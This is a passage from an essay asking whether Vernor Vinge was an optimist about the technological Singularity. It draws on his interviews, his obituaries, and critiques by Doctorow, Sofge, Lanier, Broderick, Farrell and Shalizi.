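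In 1993 Vinge had found it hard to say what a superior mind gains by being kind to an inferior one. Cooperation is at least one answer, but it works best when each mind can do something the other can't. Unaltered humans might have little to offer, and would then have to hope they needed so few resources that superior minds would keep them anyway.

It is also hard to see how an outcome can be both essentially unknowable and probably very good. Vinge could reply, as he told Ottinger, that the run-up is not unknowable. If the change is gradual and people remain part of it, they can improve their chances without being able to describe the result. He also did not treat the good outcome as automatic. In the same answer to Marshall, he said the main goal was to avoid existential threats such as nuclear war and "make progress as safe as possible".

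### Long lives and nuclear war

Some of Vinge's optimism had little to do with the Singularity. In March 2012 *Wired* published an interview with him, which Lightspeed later reprinted. The blog post *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012) gives *Wired*'s headline as "Vernor Vinge Is Optimistic About the Collapse of Civilization". He meant that survivors could rebuild faster than most people assume, because they would know it could be done and could mine the ruins of cities. He called the collapse "absolutely ghastly" and said avoiding existential threats was at the top of his to-do list.

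Vinge also thought that a lifespan of a thousand years would do society a great deal of good, and that people could probably achieve it without a Singularity. In *A singularity sensation*, a summer 2012 interview for Stanford's medical magazine, he told Costello that medicine might give people the resilience of youth at any age. He said that advice from people who were 200 or 300 years old would help the human race survive.

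The same year, Vinge spoke at Singularity University in California, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil co-founded. Brad Templeton (2012) wrote in *My interview with Vernor Vinge* that he had invited Vinge. The subject was "Group Minds", according to Vinge's own list of talks. The invitation shows that people who welcomed the Singularity wanted to hear from him, but it is poor evidence of how he thought the Singularity would turn out.

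In 2013 the website Edge asked thinkers what we should be worried about. In *MADness* (2013), Vinge chose war between great nations rather than superhuman machines. He was especially worried about war under the doctrine of Mutually Assured Destruction, in which each side deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. He considered this the one known danger that was both likely in the next few decades and able to destroy civilisation. He thought humanity had survived the twentieth century more by luck than wisdom, but he counted in its favour the billions of good, smart people and the networks that now empower them. If we can avoid blowing ourselves up, he wrote, we will have time to create things whose upside is "(worrisomely!) beyond imagination".

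This answer is among the best evidence that he was an optimist. Twenty years after the NASA talk, he was more afraid that war would prevent the marvels than that the marvels would destroy us. He still worried about the marvels, though, and he feared war partly because of automated weapons that act faster than people can judge.

### What friends and readers remembered

After Vinge died in March 2024, the science fiction fan news site File 770 quoted a tribute by his friend and fellow novelist David Brin. Brin wrote that some people had accused Vinge of "a grievous sin – that of 'optimism'". Brin was referring to Vinge's stories, which he said often showed humans overcoming their immediate problems but also posed new ones. He recalled Vinge asking, "What if we succeed? Do you think that will be the end of it?"

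More's memoir shows how appealing Vinge could make the future sound. In the 1997 interview, Vinge said that art might be among the greatest pleasures of early posthuman life, because Homer and Shakespeare would not already have done anything that required more than human ability. More also regretted that Vinge had not arranged for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival, but wrote that Vinge knew about it "and made his choice". That choice is weak evidence about his view of the future, since people decline cryonics for many reasons.

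One reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed the Singularity for years, remembered Vinge as an optimist and missed his hopefulness. The same reader described *Rainbows End*, Vinge's 2006 novel about a man who recovers from Alzheimer's disease, as an extremely optimistic vision. Another reader was grateful that Vinge had urged people so early to think about how society should approach the Singularity, but thought the world had largely wasted the chance.

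## How obituaries and critics described him

Vinge died on 20 March 2024. A sample of eleven English-language obituaries, short notices and columns gives little support to the idea that the press portrayed him as a cheerleader for the Singularity. One writer called him an optimist. Three presented him as someone who saw danger, two raised the question of human survival without describing his attitude, and five did none of these.

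### What the obituaries said

Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* most explicitly presents him as warning about AI, though the article is milder than its title. It quotes the forecast that the human era will end, but treats what happens to life on Earth afterwards as unknown. In *Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), cyberspace pioneering sci-fi author*, on the memorial site Legacy.com, San Juan wrote that Vinge had warned about AI "reaching a point beyond human control". San Juan also included a fairly hopeful quotation from 2012, in which Vinge bet that computers would favour liberty over tyranny but thought it was "not an obvious win in either direction". The Los Angeles Daily News wrote that humans "could be the worse for it".

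The New York Times obituary, which Artdaily reprinted, came closest to the essay's question. It gave the subtitle and quoted the abstract through the line about whether people can guide events so as to survive. Popular Science and San Juan quoted the abstract's forecast but stopped before that line. James Frenkel, who had edited nearly all of Vinge's work since 1981, told the Times that among the superintelligent beings in Vinge's novels, "Some are beneficent and some are malevolent." The science fiction writers' association (SFWA), in its *In Memoriam*, recalled decades of debate over whether such machines would bring "the end of humankind itself".

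The Guardian reported Vinge's forecast without calling him an optimist or a pessimist. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* and a short notice in TheWrap kept to his career. SF Encyclopedia called him the "prophet of the Singularity", which could describe either an optimist or a pessimist. In the magazine Reactor, Molly Templeton's *Vernor Vinge, 1944—2024* (2024) quoted the novelist John Scalzi, who said the idea is now so common that "it doesn't feel like it has a progenitor". That may be why so few of these writers asked what Vinge thought of it.

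The exception is CoinDesk's *Remembering ‘True Names’ Author Vernor Vinge* (2024), a column on a cryptocurrency news site. The columnist called Vinge "an eternal optimist" and his techno-optimism "infectious", but gave weak evidence for this. The passage quoted as an example is from Marvin Minsky's afterword to *True Names*. The columnist also quoted Vinge's line that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", but left out the end of the sentence, where he hopes only for outcomes "less inimical than others". The column also imagines Vinge saying that technology is a tool, although he had told Good that an ultraintelligent machine would not be one.

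### "The rapture of the nerds"

Portrayals of Vinge as cheerful are easier to find among his critics. In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, a column for *Locus*, Doctorow (2007) argued that people who think the world is always getting worse expect the decline to end in an apocalypse. He wrote that people who believe in progress need an end point too, because eventually we run out of ways to imagine life improving. Science fiction's name for that end point is the Singularity.

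The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow described "Vernor Vinge's Singularity" as the stage at which we can upload our minds into software, run them faster than our brains allow and make copies of ourselves. He called it the apocalypse that "ends the human race in rapture and joy". He also repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke name for it, "the rapture of the nerds", a reference to the belief in some Christian traditions that Christ will take believers up to heaven.

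Doctorow's account is a poor description of the 1993 essay. Vinge's four routes to the Singularity were computers, networks, interfaces and biology, and he never mentioned uploading. The closest he came was a late passage about minds that copy and merge pieces of ego, but that passage describes life after the Singularity. Doctorow's account fits Moravec's paper at the same symposium much better. Doctorow also wrote that nothing would be predictable "because everything is possible". Vinge's reason was that minds we can't understand would be in charge, which would make the future unpredictable even if a great deal remained impossible. The phrase "rapture and joy" also leaves out the possibility of human extinction.

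Some of Doctorow's readers noticed the difference, and one commented that Vinge's version depended on an ultraintelligent machine building another. A second found Doctorow's description oddly specific, since the original point was only that we can't predict what comes after a certain amount of change. Doctorow doesn't seem to have meant any harm. He was writing about how people imagine the future, and in the SFWA obituary he remembered Vinge as "a kind and empathic mentor".

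The journalist Erik Sofge used the same joke in 2014, in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, but his portrayal of Vinge is much darker. His first sentence is "In 1993, Vernor Vinge wrote a paper about the end of the world." He mentioned both human extinction and the "benevolent gods", then concluded that the Singularity is "the rapture for nerds". The way people believed in the Singularity reminded Sofge of religion, whether or not they expected to enjoy it.

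Sofge argued that the belief rests on a habit of storytelling. Science fiction writers, he said, tend to skip over how a machine becomes conscious. In *True Names*, an abandoned security program grows into a self-aware mind, and Vinge explains how in a few paragraphs of the last scene. Sofge thought that forecasters skip the same step. He cited Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do. He also cited Minsky, who in 1970 expected human-level AI in three to eight years. Both deadlines passed, and others set new ones. Sofge called this "boundless, unsupported optimism", meaning confidence that people can build such machines, not that the result will be pleasant.

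He overstated Vinge's confidence, though. He wrote that the Singularity's most urgent feature was its "near-term certainty" and that Vinge expected it by 2030 "at the absolute latest". Vinge had written that he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and he gave several reasons why it might never come.

Some of Sofge's evidence is also outdated. He quoted the writer and technologist Ramez Naam, who said that AI was not heading towards general ability and that engineers were "just building better and better specialized systems". A single model can now write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are sceptical of talk about machine gods. But in an *Economist* essay of November 2026, listed on Farrell's *Public Writing* page, they describe AI agents that solve major open problems in mathematics.

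### Does the forecast work like a faith?

The religious comparison has a stronger version than the joke. In this version, the objection is that anyone who believes Vinge's forecast, whether with joy or dread, has to accept that history has a fixed destination and organise their hopes and fears around it. That destination is an event beyond human understanding, which will probably come in their lifetime and which no government can stop. If this is what is wrong with the forecast, showing that Vinge was worried doesn't answer the objection.

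Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, made this argument at length in *One Half a Manifesto*, where he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". The most dramatic was that computers would become the masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, after which being human would be impossible or unrecognisably different. He said that a thoughtful person might respond to this prospect with awe or terror, but he objected to both because they share "a doctrine of historical predestination". He thought that treating technology as autonomous was a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who believe that the machines will decide stop taking responsibility for what they build.

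Lanier names Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler and the computer scientist Bill Joy in his essay but never mentions Vinge, so the essay is not evidence of what he thought of Vinge. However, the sixth belief he criticizes is close enough to the Singularity that his argument applies to the Singularity too.

Lanier also objected on practical grounds that software does not improve the way hardware does. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight to do the same task, partly because disk capacity had grown more quickly than the speed of the connections to the disks. Vinge, who also expected software to be the hard part, would have agreed with much of this.

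Some of Vinge's wording supports his critics. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will" sounds a lot like predestination, and he ended with a sentence about God. Sofge compared his citation of a Greg Bear story to a prophet quoting scripture. That comparison would be unfair if it rested on one citation, but by my count nine of the thirty sources Vinge listed are works of fiction, including two of his own.

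Unlike most prophets, Vinge gave dates that could turn out to be wrong and described what we should expect to see if the Singularity was not coming. He also told people that they were its initiators and could still affect how it went, which is close to the responsibility Lanier wanted them to take. The charge of faith best fits one step in his argument, from the first superhuman mind to runaway progress, because he supported it with little more than an analogy with evolution.

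The novelist and critic Damien Broderick replied to Doctorow in a comment beneath the column the day after it appeared. He was tired of MacLeod's joke and thought Vinge had answered it more than twenty years earlier. He quoted a remark from *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge's 1986 novel about the few people left on Earth after everyone else has vanished. The remark describes the coincidence of religious interest in transcendental events with objective evidence of an approaching singularity as "an ironic accident of the calendar". Broderick placed it in the novel's afterword, on page 67, but that is an odd page for an afterword, so the line may belong to a character.

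Whoever made the remark, it shows that Vinge saw the resemblance long before his critics did. Broderick added an argument from a book he wrote about the Singularity in the 1990s. He argued that the Rapture involves a returning redeemer and a last judgment, while nobody expects Jesus to return at the Singularity. He wrote that the idea is a metaphor taken from the upward curve of an exponential graph, and that everything else is guesswork mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads".

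Broderick's reply answers MacLeod well but Lanier only partially. Lanier objected to how people hold the belief, and they can hold a belief about graphs as dogmatically as one about angels. Whether the evidence is "objective" enough to support the forecast is itself in dispute. Broderick also conceded a lot with his last phrase, because most of what people say about life after the Singularity falls under "everything else".

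### How Vinge became mixed up with Kurzweil

Another version of the religious charge concerns motive. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, which introduced the engineering magazine's 2008 special report on the Singularity, complained that believers predict fabulous advances in a period "so conveniently short" that they themselves might live forever. This worry is fair when a forecaster badly wants the forecast to come true soon, but it hardly fits Vinge, who wished the Singularity were a thousand years away.

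The magazine was mostly referring to Ray Kurzweil, whom it called the leading spokesman for "the life-everlasting version". Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, twelve years after Vinge's essay. According to Farrell's summary, it predicts that the change will come in 2045 and that humans will become immortal, spread intelligence through the universe, and eventually merge into God. Vinge had also imagined immortality and quoted Dyson on God, but as part of a best case that he found philosophically troubling, whereas Kurzweil predicted that something like them would happen.

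Readers could easily confuse Vinge's views with Kurzweil's. Both men used the word "singularity" for the same event, and Kurzweil's long book about it was a bestseller. The *Spectrum* report credited Vinge's essay with launching "the modern singularity movement" and gave him the last word in an issue largely about Kurzweil's claims. Sofge treated the two men as a pair of luminaries whose predicted dates differed slightly. I think this probably led people to attribute Kurzweil's hopes to Vinge, but that is an inference. The obituaries in the *Times*, Popular Science and CoinDesk don't mention Kurzweil, so the confusion probably comes more from the argument over the movement than from the press in 2024.

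Altered reprints may have contributed. The table compares Vinge's own copy with two others.

| Copy | Title | Abstract | "Benevolent gods" | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge's own | The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon (Vinge) | Technological Singularity | No | No | Yes |
| Kurzweil's site (Vinge) | What is the Singularity? | No | Yes | Yes |

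Without the subtitle and abstract, readers no longer learn at the start that the essay is about survival. The word "survive" appears only once in the Carnegie Mellon copy, where it refers to the universe. But neither that copy nor the one on Kurzweil's site makes the essay optimistic. The Carnegie Mellon copy also lacks some hopeful parts, including the wish to become a god and the word "rampant" before "technological optimism". Kurzweil's site keeps the grim passages, and its editor's note quotes the line about the end of the human era and links to Vinge's version.

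*Whole Earth Review* printed Vinge's essay as "Technological Singularity" in December 1993, so Kurzweil's circle did not invent the shorter title. The magazine's guest editor recalled that Vinge revised the text himself. *The Transhumanist Reader* used the same title in 2013 and gave the full title in a note. Other copies, including The Decoder's, keep the abstract.

An altered title appears to have spread to at least one reference site. On History of Information, *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* gives the NASA paper's title as "What is the Singularity?", though it quotes the forecast from the abstract. The reprints also can't explain Doctorow's mistake, because no version of the essay describes uploading. I think they had a small influence at most.

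### Vinge's fork

Farrell traced both the hopeful and the fearful views of AI to Vinge. *The Singularity is Nigh!*, which he published in December 2023, three months before Vinge died, compared the dispute over AI to a religious schism between a sect that worships progress and one that is terrified of godlike machines. Farrell called both sects "accidental by-products of science fiction". Kurzweil took up the hopeful view, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher whom Vinge deeply influenced, took up the fearful one and founded a movement partly to stop AI from destroying humankind.

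According to Farrell, Vinge thought things could go well if machines made people smarter and badly if machines replaced them. This simplifies Vinge's essay, in which he also expressed doubts about the safety of enhancement.

In *Vico's Singularity*, published a few weeks after Vinge's death, Farrell (2024) named the choice between these futures "Vinge's Fork". He also qualified his own history, noting that the people who want to accelerate AI owe a great deal to the philosopher Nick Land. Land celebrated a "technocapital singularity" in which markets and machines tear the human world apart, a view far from Vinge's. Farrell saw behind both camps an older worry about whether people can understand the vast systems they have made, and he concluded that our imagined future is "only superficially the future that Vinge made".

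Vinge's connection to those who fear AI is clearer. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) traced *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of runaway machine intelligence, back to the 1993 essay, and wrote that Vinge suspected the results "would be disturbing". Farrell acknowledged that the scenario never mentions the Singularity. Its central mechanism, AI that speeds up the building of better AI, is as much Good's idea as Vinge's.

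*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) begins with Vinge because Farrell and Shalizi want people to stop thinking in his terms. In their summary, either out-of-control machines casually eliminate humanity, or humans become "as gods, with super-human servitors at our command". They call it a scandal that this dream from the 1990s still shapes the debate. The second outcome is roughly the Asimov dream, which Vinge loved but expected competition to prevent.

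They propose to treat large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as a social technology comparable to markets and bureaucracies. A price reduces many facts about production to one number that a buyer can act on, and a government statistic similarly summarizes a population. In their view, a language model is a compressed summary of an enormous amount of human writing, and using one connects you indirectly with the people who wrote it. They think it is a mistake to see these models as developing into agents with their own motives. They would rather study who gains or loses power when the new summaries conflict with the old ones, and what the summaries leave out.

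This research programme is useful, and it covers harms that both alternatives miss. It is less complete as a reply to Vinge, because an idea from science fiction can still be true and he did not tie his argument to any one kind of machine. Farrell and Shalizi also say that the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. That is close to von Neumann's sense of the word, which Vinge had set aside because it left out minds greater than ours. Their disagreement with Vinge about whether such minds are coming remains unresolved.
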